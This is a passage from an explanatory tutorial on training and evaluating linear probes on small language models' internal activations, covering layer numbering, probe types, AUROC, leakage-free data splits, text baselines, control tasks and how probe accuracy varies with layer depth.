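# Choosing which layers and representations to probe in small language models, and testing probes on new data

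## What a probe reads, and the choices it requires

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to detect some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, or some property of the model's own state. The language model's weights stay fixed during this training. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for one token at one point in the network, and even a small model computes more than a thousand of these vectors for a ten-token sentence. What a probe can detect depends on which activations it receives, and a choice that works well on familiar text can fail on other kinds, such as source code.

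In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to the features at every layer of image-recognition networks, without letting the classifiers influence the networks. The classes became steadily easier to separate at deeper layers, but this may not hold for language models.

### One forward pass

Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 16 layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries. The model then looks up a vector of 2,048 numbers for each token in a table. This vector, called the input embedding, counts as layer 0.

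Sixteen transformer blocks follow, each consisting of an attention module and a feedforward network. Attention computes, for every token, a set of weights over that token and the ones before it, and uses the weights to bring in information from their vectors. The feedforward network works on each token's vector separately. Both modules add their output to the vector that was already there. If x is a token's vector on entering a block, and N₁ and N₂ are normalisation steps that rescale it, then

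x′ = x + Attention(N₁(x))

x″ = x′ + Feedforward(N₂(x′))

where the attention term also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running vector as the residual stream: the sum of the input embedding and everything that the blocks have added so far. Whatever one block writes there persists unless a later block cancels it. After the last block the model normalises the residual stream once more, applies a final linear map, and turns the resulting scores into a probability for each possible next token.

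*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes in its description of the architecture that only the last position has access to the whole input, because attention runs only backwards. At layer 0, each position has access only to its own token. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probes Pythia-2.8B on the names of places and historical figures, 97% of which the tokenizer splits into more than one token. A layer-0 probe at the end of such a name receives only the vector for the last word piece, since the pieces are not combined until attention in later layers.

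Layer numbering conventions differ. If layer 0 is the input embedding, layer 1 is the residual stream after the first block, and in a 16-block model layer 16 is the residual stream after the last. The Hugging Face library returns its list of activations in the same order, but *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents that for Llama and Qwen2 models, only the final entry comes after the final normalisation. That paper counts blocks from zero, so its "layer 0" is the output of the first block.

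The term "embedding" causes even more confusion. An input embedding belongs to one token and exists before any block has run. A text embedding is one vector that represents a whole text, and it usually comes from deep inside the model. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) make text embeddings by averaging the activations of all ordinary tokens at a chosen place in the model. They then score these embeddings on 24 classification tasks from a text-embedding benchmark. Many authors also call any residual-stream vector "the embedding", which Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoid.

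### The linear probe and the mass-mean probe

Write h for an activation and y for the label, 1 if the property is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear probe computes

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w·h is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. For a residual-stream vector of Llama 3.2 1B the whole probe consists of 2,049 numbers. Regularised logistic regression finds them by minimising

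−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum penalizes confident mistakes on the training examples. The last term penalizes large weights, which matters because 2,048 coordinates can separate a few hundred examples perfectly, even when the labels are random. The problem is convex, so the fit can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

A penalty on the weights favours coordinates with large values, because these need only small weights, so researchers usually standardise each coordinate first. In *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), which studies a world action model (a network that produces actions rather than text), the means and standard deviations come from the training split alone, both classes carry equal total weight, and the penalty excludes b.

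The mass-mean probe needs no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, subtract the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and use the difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, as the probe's direction. After the data is centred, the probe computes the probability that an example is positive as sigmoid(θ·h), where h is the example's activation.

The two methods can disagree, and a toy case with two-dimensional activations shows why. Suppose that truth moves an activation by one unit along (1, 0), forwards for true statements and backwards for false ones. Suppose also that some unrelated feature moves it by two units either way along (0.6, 0.8), which is not at right angles to the truth direction. Four statements cover the combinations:

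| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, feature positive | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| True, feature negative | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| False, feature positive | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| False, feature negative | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −0.8 |

The difference of the class means points along (1, 0), the true direction, but the unrelated feature also changes the scores along it. Logistic regression with a light penalty finds a direction close to (0.8, −0.6), where that feature has no effect on the scores, and separates the four cases perfectly. It classifies better here, but its direction is a less accurate guide to how the model represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected mass-mean probe, sigmoid(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. The correction tilts the boundary much as logistic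 regression does, and they use it only when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

On real activations, the difference in accuracy tends to be small. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether a model's answer is correct. Across nine models, several geometric classifiers, including one based on distance to the class means, scored within 0.02 AUROC (explained below) of the linear probe. With only a few dozen labels, using the two class means worked better. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracies for logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, reasonable ones for mass-mean probes, and lower ones for small neural networks. Simple linear probes are a sensible default, though mass-mean probes did worse than logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model that Marks and Tegmark tested.

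### Scoring a probe

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The table above has two true and two false statements, which make four true-false pairs. Along (1, 0), the true statement with score 2.2 scores above both false ones. The true statement with score −0.2 scores above the false one at −2.2 but below the one at 0.2. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Along (0.8, −0.6), all four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1.

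An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. Accuracy on the same scores is different. With the threshold at zero, the mass-mean direction classifies only two of the four statements correctly, or 50%. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it would not change if every score rose by ten, but a deployed detector with a fixed threshold would then flag everything.

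### Readable and used

A high score on held-out examples shows that the property can be read linearly from the activations, provided that baselines and control tasks (the same exercise with random labels) rule out memorisation. It does not show that the model uses the property. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this limitation to training the probe separately from the model and scoring it without reference to the model's own predictions. Testing for use requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Belinkov reviews, Elazar and colleagues repeatedly fitted linear probes for a property, projected the directions the probes found out of the representation, and measured how much worse the model then predicted words. They found that removing an easily read property did not necessarily have much effect on word prediction.

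Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models on nested brackets. In the string ([{}]) the number of open brackets after each token runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and a linear probe recovered this depth from the residual stream with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder tasks. Removing the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. Further interventions suggested that the attention module does use the readable geometry to determine where to attend, so decodability and causal use were not completely separate.

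Results in larger models are more mixed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder latents, which are learned features that together represent the activations, with only a few active at once. Removing latents that mattered both to the probe and to the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true/false answers. Removing the same number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The fitting method can also matter. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B to make it treat false statements as true. The mass-mean direction from one dataset achieved 77% of the full effect and the logistic-regression direction 13%, although both classified statements about equally well.

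A probe's failure, like its success, is poor evidence of what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, even though swapping those activations changed the model's answer. A linear probe's poor performance shows only that the property is hard to read linearly from the activations probed.

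A detector can rely on a property that the model never uses, as long as the probe can still read that property in the texts the detector will be used on. Supporting a claim about how the model reaches its answers also requires the intervention.

### Small models

Researchers have not agreed on a line between small and large language models, so *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024) treats size as relative. In *Small Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) set their range at 100 million to 5 billion parameters and expect the upper limit to rise as devices gain memory. A stricter limit of about 3 billion parameters is convenient for probing. This range includes GPT-2, the smaller Pythia models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Anyone can download these models' weights and record their activations at every layer without much hardware.

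Small models generally have fewer layers and narrower vectors, but a smaller model is not always shallower. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) points out that SmolLM2-360M has 32 blocks, more than the 1.7-billion-parameter model in the same family. The other figures below come from Lu and colleagues and Odonnat and colleagues. The last column multiplies layers by width to give the number of values per token needed to probe every layer.

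| Model | Layers | Width | Residual-stream numbers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 32 | 960 | 30,720 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 24,576 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 32,768 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 1,152 | 29,952 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 24 | 2,048 | 49,152 |
| Gemma 3 12B, for comparison | 48 | 3,840 | 184,320 |

Layer numbers are hard to compare across models because depths differ so much. Layer 12 is three quarters of the way through Llama 3.2 1B but a quarter of the way through Gemma 3 12B. Comparing layers by relative depth, their position as a percentage of the model's total layers, is fairer.

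Small models take less compute to probe, but abstract properties may be harder to find in them. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-7B grouped statements about numbers by surface features, such as the presence of the word "eighty", while the 13B and 70B versions separated true statements from false ones more clearly. All three models have more than 3 billion parameters, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about smaller models.

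### Counting the choices

Anyone who trains a probe has to settle on a layer, a site within the layer, a set of tokens, and the data for training and testing. For the site, Odonnat and colleagues record eight outputs in every block: the two normalisation steps, the attention module, the residual stream after attention and again after the feedforward network, and three stages inside the feedforward network. For the tokens there are at least four common pooling rules, which take the last token, the mean, the maximum or a learned weighting. Llama 3.2 1B therefore offers

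16 layers × 8 sites × 4 pooling rules = 512 candidates

before any decision about data. With a single pooling rule, nine models and 24 tasks, Odonnat and colleagues already needed over 54,000 evaluations.

Fitting 512 linear probes on a small model takes little compute, but choosing among them is harder because luck can inflate the best test score. Suppose none of the probes carried any information and the test set held 100 examples, half of them positive. Each probe would get 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and the best of 512 independent probes would reach about 65% by luck. Real probes are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the inflation is smaller in practice but still present. Odonnat and colleagues therefore call the gains from their best layer and site "oracle" gains, meaning upper bounds that cannot be obtained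 without access to the test results. An unbiased estimate of the chosen probe's accuracy requires examples that were not used to choose it.

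## Setting up a fair comparison

An experimenter has to set those examples aside before fitting any probe. The comparison then runs in six steps:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets, keeping everything that comes from one source item in the same set.
2. Run the language model once over every text and save (cache) the activations.
3. Standardise each coordinate, using the mean and standard deviation of the training set only.
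4. Tune the strength of the penalty on the weights separately at each layer.
5. Choose the layer on the validation set.
6. Score the chosen probe once on the test set.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, took most of these steps with Llama 3.2 3B. They had 400 short descriptions of situations for each of ten emotions, such as "afraid" and "grateful", and held back a fifth of them for the test. They ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, using each fifth in turn to validate a probe trained on the other four. They used the results to choose a penalty for layer 0 and for each of the 28 layers, and then to choose a layer. Layer 11 had the highest cross-validated accuracy, 65.6%. Its probe classified 63.6% of the test descriptions correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing.

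If the activations are cached, the language model has to run only once, however many probes are trained. For Llama 3.2 1B, one pooled vector at layer 0 and at each of the 16 layers is 34,816 numbers per text, or about 70 kilobytes at two bytes each, so 4,000 texts take up about 280 megabytes. Saving the vectors for every token instead would take about 28 gigabytes if each text had 100 tokens. The cache should also include each text's source item, which is used to split the data, and its number of tokens, which is used for the length baseline.

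### Splitting by source item

A source item is something that several examples come from, such as a question with several paraphrases or a person with several recorded facts. If some of those examples are in the training set and others are in the test set, a probe can score well by using features specific to that item.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an error of this kind in an earlier version of the paper. The data were pairs of replies to the same request, labelled by which reply a person preferred, and the model was Ouro-2.6B, which runs its layers four times per token. One probe classified the difference Δ between the two replies' activations. Each pair appeared in the data twice, as Δ with a positive label and as −Δ with a negative one, and the original split assigned these rows to the training and test sets at random. A pair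 could therefore have one row in each set. Because w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ) for probe weights w, a probe that had learned to classify Δ correctly would also get −Δ right. Accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5% after Kirin split the data by pair, added more data and fixed a truncation fault.

Leakage can also push a score down. Kirin's other probe labelled each reply on its own, and 74% of the test replies had a partner in the training set with the same conversation but the opposite label. The probe tended to give a test reply its partner's label and scored 21.75%, far below chance. With both replies in each pair on the same side of the split, it scored 54.9%. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244 with pairs split and 0.56 with pairs kept together. The leaky accuracies would have been no sound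 basis for choosing a layer.

How much this overlap inflates the score depends on the probe and the data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares splits of questions about scientists. A small neural-network probe on a Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.867 when questions about the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.681 when they could not. Another detection method in the same comparison lost only about 0.02. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), keeping all variants of a problem on the same side of the split changed AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. Since nobody can tell in advance which case applies, it is sensible to split by item and check that no item appears on both sides.

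Splitting data by item requires deciding what counts as an item. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) probed for properties such as a word's last letter and kept each word on one side of the split. They point out that two different words can still end in the same token, so part of what the probe learned may be about tokens rather than spelling. Exact duplicates are easier to handle. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) normalised the prompts and responses in one of their datasets and removed repeats before splitting.

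### Fitting every layer on equal terms

Standardizing activations with means and standard deviations from the whole dataset leaks some information about the test examples into training. The leak is usually small, but it is easy to avoid. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) recomputes these statistics, along with a reduction of the activations to 16 principal components, within each training fold.

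Each layer needs its own penalty strength, partly because activations differ in scale between layers. Halving every coordinate doubles the weights a probe needs, which quadruples the penalty. Yen measured an average activation length of 393 at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B and 273 at layer 28, so on raw activations the same penalty strength would weigh about twice as heavily at layer 28.

Garg and colleagues used the same penalty for every layer, on unscaled activations, when they compared the layers of three 8-billion-parameter models. They had more than 6,000 examples per model, so the penalty probably mattered little. With a few hundred examples, it could change which layer looks best. Standardising the activations removes most of the difference in scale between layers, but the best penalty also depends on how many directions carry the property, which can vary with depth.

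### Baselines from the text alone

Activations are worth the trouble only if a probe on them beats a classifier that uses the text directly. The usual choice is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. It counts the words in each text, gives rare words more weight (a scheme called TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the counts. Bollepally and colleagues report this baseline alongside several others:

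| Classifier, ten emotions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class mean, layer 11 | 52.1% |
| Probe on layer 0 | 54.5% |
| TF-IDF | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe beats guessing by 54 points but beats word counts by only nine, and the nine-point margin better measures what the model's layers contribute. Layer 0 and TF-IDF score almost the same because Bollepally and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text. A linear probe on layer 0 therefore adds up one score per token, much as the TF-IDF classifier adds up one weight per word.

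On some popular detection tasks, word counts do so well that a probe has little room to improve on them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that TF-IDF, a weighted word count, reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on detecting toxic text and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Kazei fitted four text-only baselines to each task and reported the probe's lead over the strongest. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the last prompt token beat that baseline by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. It led by only 2.4 points at predicting whether the answer would be correct, which is within the variation between folds.

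Text length is the easiest baseline to compute. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* includes a classifier for unsafe prompts that uses only the number of characters. In Kirin's data, the longer reply was preferred in 51.8% of pairs, so a preference for length can't account for the probe's 61.5%. Length matters more in other tasks, including code correctness. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) scores prompt length alone and also removes its linear effect from the activations.

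Balancing the data by length may not be enough. Acharya and colleagues probed models for how often a given letter occurs in a word, using a sample in which each count was well represented. A letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length alone predicted the count with an accuracy of 0.439, compared with 0.311 for always guessing the most common count. After they matched the lengths, the number of repeated letters still predicted the answer with an accuracy of 0.59. Most of the models' probes beat the baselines based on the word alone only after the researchers also held that number constant and balanced the choice of letter.

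### A perfect score at layer 0

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 1B to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The sentences were fixed templates filled in with adjectives, with 144 for training and 48 for testing, and no test adjective appeared in training. The probe classified every test sentence correctly at layer 0, before any attention or feedforward module had run. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 through nearly all 26 layers and dipped slightly in the deepest ones. The layer 0 probe worked on unseen adjectives because words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar input embeddings.

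Leung then changed the label so that it depended on the adjective and on negation together: "wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. No classifier that adds up one score per word can get all four right. Let g, t and n be the scores of "wonderful", "terrible" and "not", and let c be the score of everything else in the sentence. Correct answers require

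g + c > 0 and t + n + c > 0

t + c < 0 and g + n + c < 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives g + t + n + 2c > 0, but adding the two in the second gives g + t + n + 2c < 0, a contradiction. As expected, the probe at layer 0 scored 0.500. Accuracy rose to 0.73 at layer 4 and 0.97 at layer 6, and was 1.000 from layer 8 onward.

Both probes are perfect at layer 8, but only the second result depends on what the model's layers computed. Success at layer 0 is useful to someone who just wants a sentiment detector, because a classifier that uses much less compute would be enough. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know where in the network a property becomes readable.

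Subtracting the layer-0 score from a later layer's score gives a rough measure of what the layers add, but it can mislead. Suppose a layer holds only what the word itself leaves open, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in this sentence. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on that layer would do worse than one on layer 0, and the difference would be negative. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the probe both vectors instead. With B for the layer-0 vector and h for the later activation, they compute

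score of a probe on [B, h] − score of a probe on [B, 0]

where the zeros only fill the space. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer text model, plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available at layer 0 fades.

### Shuffled labels and untrained models

An experimenter can check the pipeline by shuffling the training labels and repeating the whole procedure. The test score should then fall to chance, as it did for Bollepally and colleagues, and a clearly higher score suggests a fault. If several examples from one item share a label, they should still share one after the shuffle, because shuffling their labels separately destroys the overlap that makes leakage visible.

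One shuffle is not enough when the test set is small, and averaging over many gives a steadier figure. In Leung's first experiment, the real accuracy at layer 3 was 1.000 and the reported gap between real and shuffled accuracy was 0.73, so the shuffled probe must have scored about 0.27, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

Random directions are a stricter test when a probe is trained on one dataset and tested on another. Yen trained a probe on one kind of conflict between a text and a model's knowledge, then tested it on 170 statements that showed another kind. At layer 28 of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.98. The middle 95% of random directions ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 on the same statements, so even a score of 0.9 would have been weak evidence that the probe worked on the new kind of conflict.

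An untrained model shows how much a probe can get from the architecture and the input alone. A network with random weights still mixes information about the words into its activations, and Belinkov notes that probes can decode a good deal from them. The Pythia models include a checkpoint from before the first training step, which *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses to separate what was readable before training from what training added. Its other controls include a probe on random numbers in an array of the same shape as the activations, which shows how well a probe of that size can fit features unrelated to the text.

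### Control tasks and selectivity

Shuffled labels have no pattern to learn, so they can't show how much of a good score comes from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a task that a probe can solve only in that way. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to each occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. A probe can do well on new sentences only if it identifies the word and has memorised the word's tag. They then define

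selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their experiments used ELMo, an early recurrent language model with two main layers, and included an untrained version. The figures are percentages for accuracy and percentage points for selectivity:

| Representation | Linear probe: real task | Linear probe: control task | Linear probe: selectivity | Small neural network: selectivity |
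|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 8.8 |

Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, which hardly beat probes on the untrained network. But the layer 2 probes are clearly more selective than both. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to extract from layer 1, and that probes there use it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

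Selectivity depends on the probe family as well as on the layer. At layer 1 of ELMo, the neural network probe tagged 97.3% of words correctly, almost the same as the linear probe, but it also reached 92.8% accuracy on the control task. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points, with no change in ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang accept this, and they meant selectivity to show how much a given probe can memorise. To compare layers, they keep the probe the same. Hewitt and colleagues add that choosing a probe family means making a hypothesis about how the activations encode a property. If the question is whether a linear probe can read the property, a larger network's low selectivity doesn't count against the answer. This reply works for comparisons between layers, but selectivities from different probe families remain hard to compare. *Information-Theoretic Probing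 with Minimum Description Length* (2020) argues that codelength, which is measured in bits, needs less tuning of the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is nothing like language, because "love" must always have the same tag, whether it is a noun or a verb. It proposes comparing each representation with a simplified version of itself. According to Belinkov, later work found the two comparisons almost equivalent in theory and in practice. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing to a random task. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on the random task, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

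Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences, but the idea extends to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from step-by-step reasoning in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The probes predict which activations lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could use position as a shortcut. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For a property of whole texts, shuffling labels among texts of similar length would control for length in the same way.

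### The best of many layers

The luck that inflates the best of 512 candidates also inflates the best score in a layer sweep, which trains the same probe at every layer. Suppose that the true accuracy is 0.8 at every layer and that the test set has 100 items. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The highest of 25 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.97 standard deviations above the mean. If the layers were independent, the best of 25 would therefore score about 0.08 too high, at 0.88, and which layer scored highest would be due only to chance.

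The similarity between real layers reduces this bias. If the errors at every pair of layers have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 0.08 to about 0.025. A test set of 1,000 items would give the same reduction if the layers were independent.

Acharya and colleagues measured the bias from picking the best layer in 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 12 layers per model and about 800 examples per task. They divided the examples into three folds and chose the layer for each fold using the accuracies on the other two. Taking the best layer instead gave accuracies 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task. They acknowledge that the separation was incomplete, because the probes whose scores decided the layer for one fold had partly trained on that fold. A fully nested design avoids this by choosing the penalty and layer separately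 within each training portion, but it requires fitting many more probes.

A bias of one or two points is harmless when a probe leads its baseline by 20 points, but not when it leads by two. Kazei compared the best of 29 layers with the best of four baselines and warned that the probe's lead will be slightly positive even if the activations add nothing. After a test with permuted labels, Kazei advised against treating leads of about one point as evidence. Making these choices on held-out folds removes the bias for data of the same kind, though the best layer may differ on new data.

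### Implementation faults

Several coding errors produce plausible numbers and no error message. The most common is probably a layer number that is off by one. Garg and colleagues explain that entry 20 in the Hugging Face library's list of activations is the output of what the code calls block 19. Someone who picks entry 20 and then attaches a detector to block 20 will feed it activations from one layer too deep. Comparing the vector from the list with the vector from the block, for the same text, catches the error.

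That check fails at the last layer of models whose final entry already includes the final normalisation. The drop in activation length that Yen measured at layer 28 occurred at this normalisation step. Kazei had the same problem with Qwen3-1.7B, because the probes used normalised activations but the interventions changed the residual stream before normalisation. A probe refitted to the unnormalised activations was just as accurate, but adding its direction to the model's activations had half the effect.

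Pooling can unintentionally encode text length in the vector given to a probe. Texts in a batch need a common length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If a 20-token text sits in a batch of width 100 and the code averages all 100 positions, four fifths of the average comes from padding, and that share varies with text length. The start token that many tokenizers add has a similar effect. It can't attend to anything after it, so its vector at a given layer is the same for every text, and it contributes that fixed vector divided by T to an average over T tokens. Bollepally and colleagues left both kinds of token out of the average. Taking the last position also fails if the padding is on the right, because that position then holds a padding token.

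Chat models can also receive a duplicate start token, because their templates often insert one and the tokenizer can add another when it processes the finished text. Yen found this duplicate with Mistral-7B, where a probe scored close to chance, and found that removing it changed both the AUROC and the choice of layer.

Truncation can delete the text that a comparison depends on. Kirin's pairs of conversations differed only in the final reply, but the tokenizer kept only the first 384 tokens. After truncation, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs were identical, including 34 that had been identical from the start. The scoring rule counted every tie as an error, so accuracy was 56.5% overall but 61.5% on the pairs that still differed. Counting identical inputs before training would have revealed the problem.

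## Choosing the layer

A layer sweep gives one score per layer. The shape of the curve of scores against relative depth helps an experimenter decide where to probe. The plot should also show chance, the strongest text-only baseline and an error bar at each layer. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) plots the error, 1 − AUROC, on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise in AUROC from 0.98 to 0.99 looks as large as one from 0.80 to 0.90, because both halve the error.

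### Four shapes of the curve

High probe accuracy at layer 0 suggests that the words alone are enough to predict the property, as they were in Leung's first sentiment experiment. Accuracy at later layers is still informative about the model, because some properties stay readable through the last layer and others fade.

The curve for Leung's negation task rises and then stays flat. This suggests that the model combines information from several words over the first layers and that the result stays readable in later layers. A plateau at a perfect score can hide differences between layers, which harder examples or fewer training labels may reveal.

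Probe accuracy also often peaks in the middle layers. In the emotion experiment by Bollepally and colleagues, cross-validated accuracy was highest at layer 11 of 28. The fall after a peak means only that a linear probe does worse on the later layers. Later blocks may have cancelled the direction that carried the property, moved the property into a nonlinear form, or added large unrelated components that make the direction harder to find from a limited number of examples.

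The last shape rises all the way to the final layer. This may mean that the property is closely tied to the model's output, that the model has too few layers for a fall to show, or that the probe was badly fitted at the earlier layers.

A probe's accuracy at the earliest layers depends on which tokens supply the activations. At layer 0, a last-token probe uses the vector of a single token, so if every text ends with the same template token, its accuracy is exactly chance. The rise in later layers may show only that attention carries information from the other words to the last position. A probe on the average of all tokens already includes every word at layer 0, so the same property can give a rising curve with last-token probing and a high, flat curve with averaging.

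### Sweeps in which a middle layer wins

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took text embeddings from every layer of several models, including Pythia, Llama 3, BERT (which learns by filling in masked words) and Mamba (which replaces attention with a running state). They scored the embeddings on 32 English tasks covering classification, sentence similarity, clustering, reranking and deciding whether two texts match. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2 to 16 percentage points on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

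*Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024) had already reported averages for three models. LLM2Vec is a version of Llama 3 adapted to make text embeddings.

| Model | Tasks on which the last layer is not the best | Average score, last layer | Average score, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 100% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.6% | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| LLM2Vec 8B | 100% | 64.7% | 66.8% |

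The percentages of tasks on which an earlier layer beats the last are weaker evidence than they seem. Pythia-410M has 24 layers, so if all of them were equally good and only noise separated their scores, an earlier layer would still score best on 23 of every 24 tasks, or 95.8%. The gain of 3.5 points is more informative, but it is also partly luck if the best layer is picked separately for each task. The strongest evidence is Skean and colleagues' curve of scores averaged over all 32 tasks, because a single middle layer has to outscore the last one on average.

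These tasks also differ from ordinary probing because only the classification tasks involve fitting a classifier. The other 22 compare embeddings directly, by distance or cosine similarity, so a few large irrelevant coordinates can distort a layer's score. A fitted probe could give those coordinates little weight.

Wu and Wei ran a sweep with a fitted probe on the last token. Their texts were short factual statements in pairs, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The wrong answer in each pair is a correct answer for somebody else, so single words are a poor guide to the truth. They trained on 100,000 labels at every layer of seven Qwen2.5 models, five of which appear here:

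| Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC lost by using the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 18 | 64% | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 27 | 75% | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, for comparison | 28 | 19 | 68% | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, for comparison | 80 | 64 | 80% | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60. In every model, it then rose to a peak between 64% and 80% of the depth and fell again. The choice of layer matters most in the small models, where using the last layer instead of the peak layer lowers AUROC three to five times as much as in the 72-billion-parameter model. This is partly because the larger models' probes make fewer errors to begin with.

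The peaks in this table are past the middle of the model, but Bollepally and colleagues report an earlier one, at 39% of the depth. A middle layer is therefore a starting point for a search. Odonnat and colleagues suggest 60% of the depth as a fixed default, but for a normalisation output, not the residual stream.

### Word identity and inflection

The best layer depends on the property being probed, even when the model, tokens and probe stay the same. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained two kinds of probe on the same words. One predicted the lemma, or dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share, and the other predicted the inflection, which "walked" and "jumped" share. They tested 25 models, 17 of them below 3 billion parameters, on annotated sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. When the tokenizer split a word, they probed the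 residual stream at its last token.

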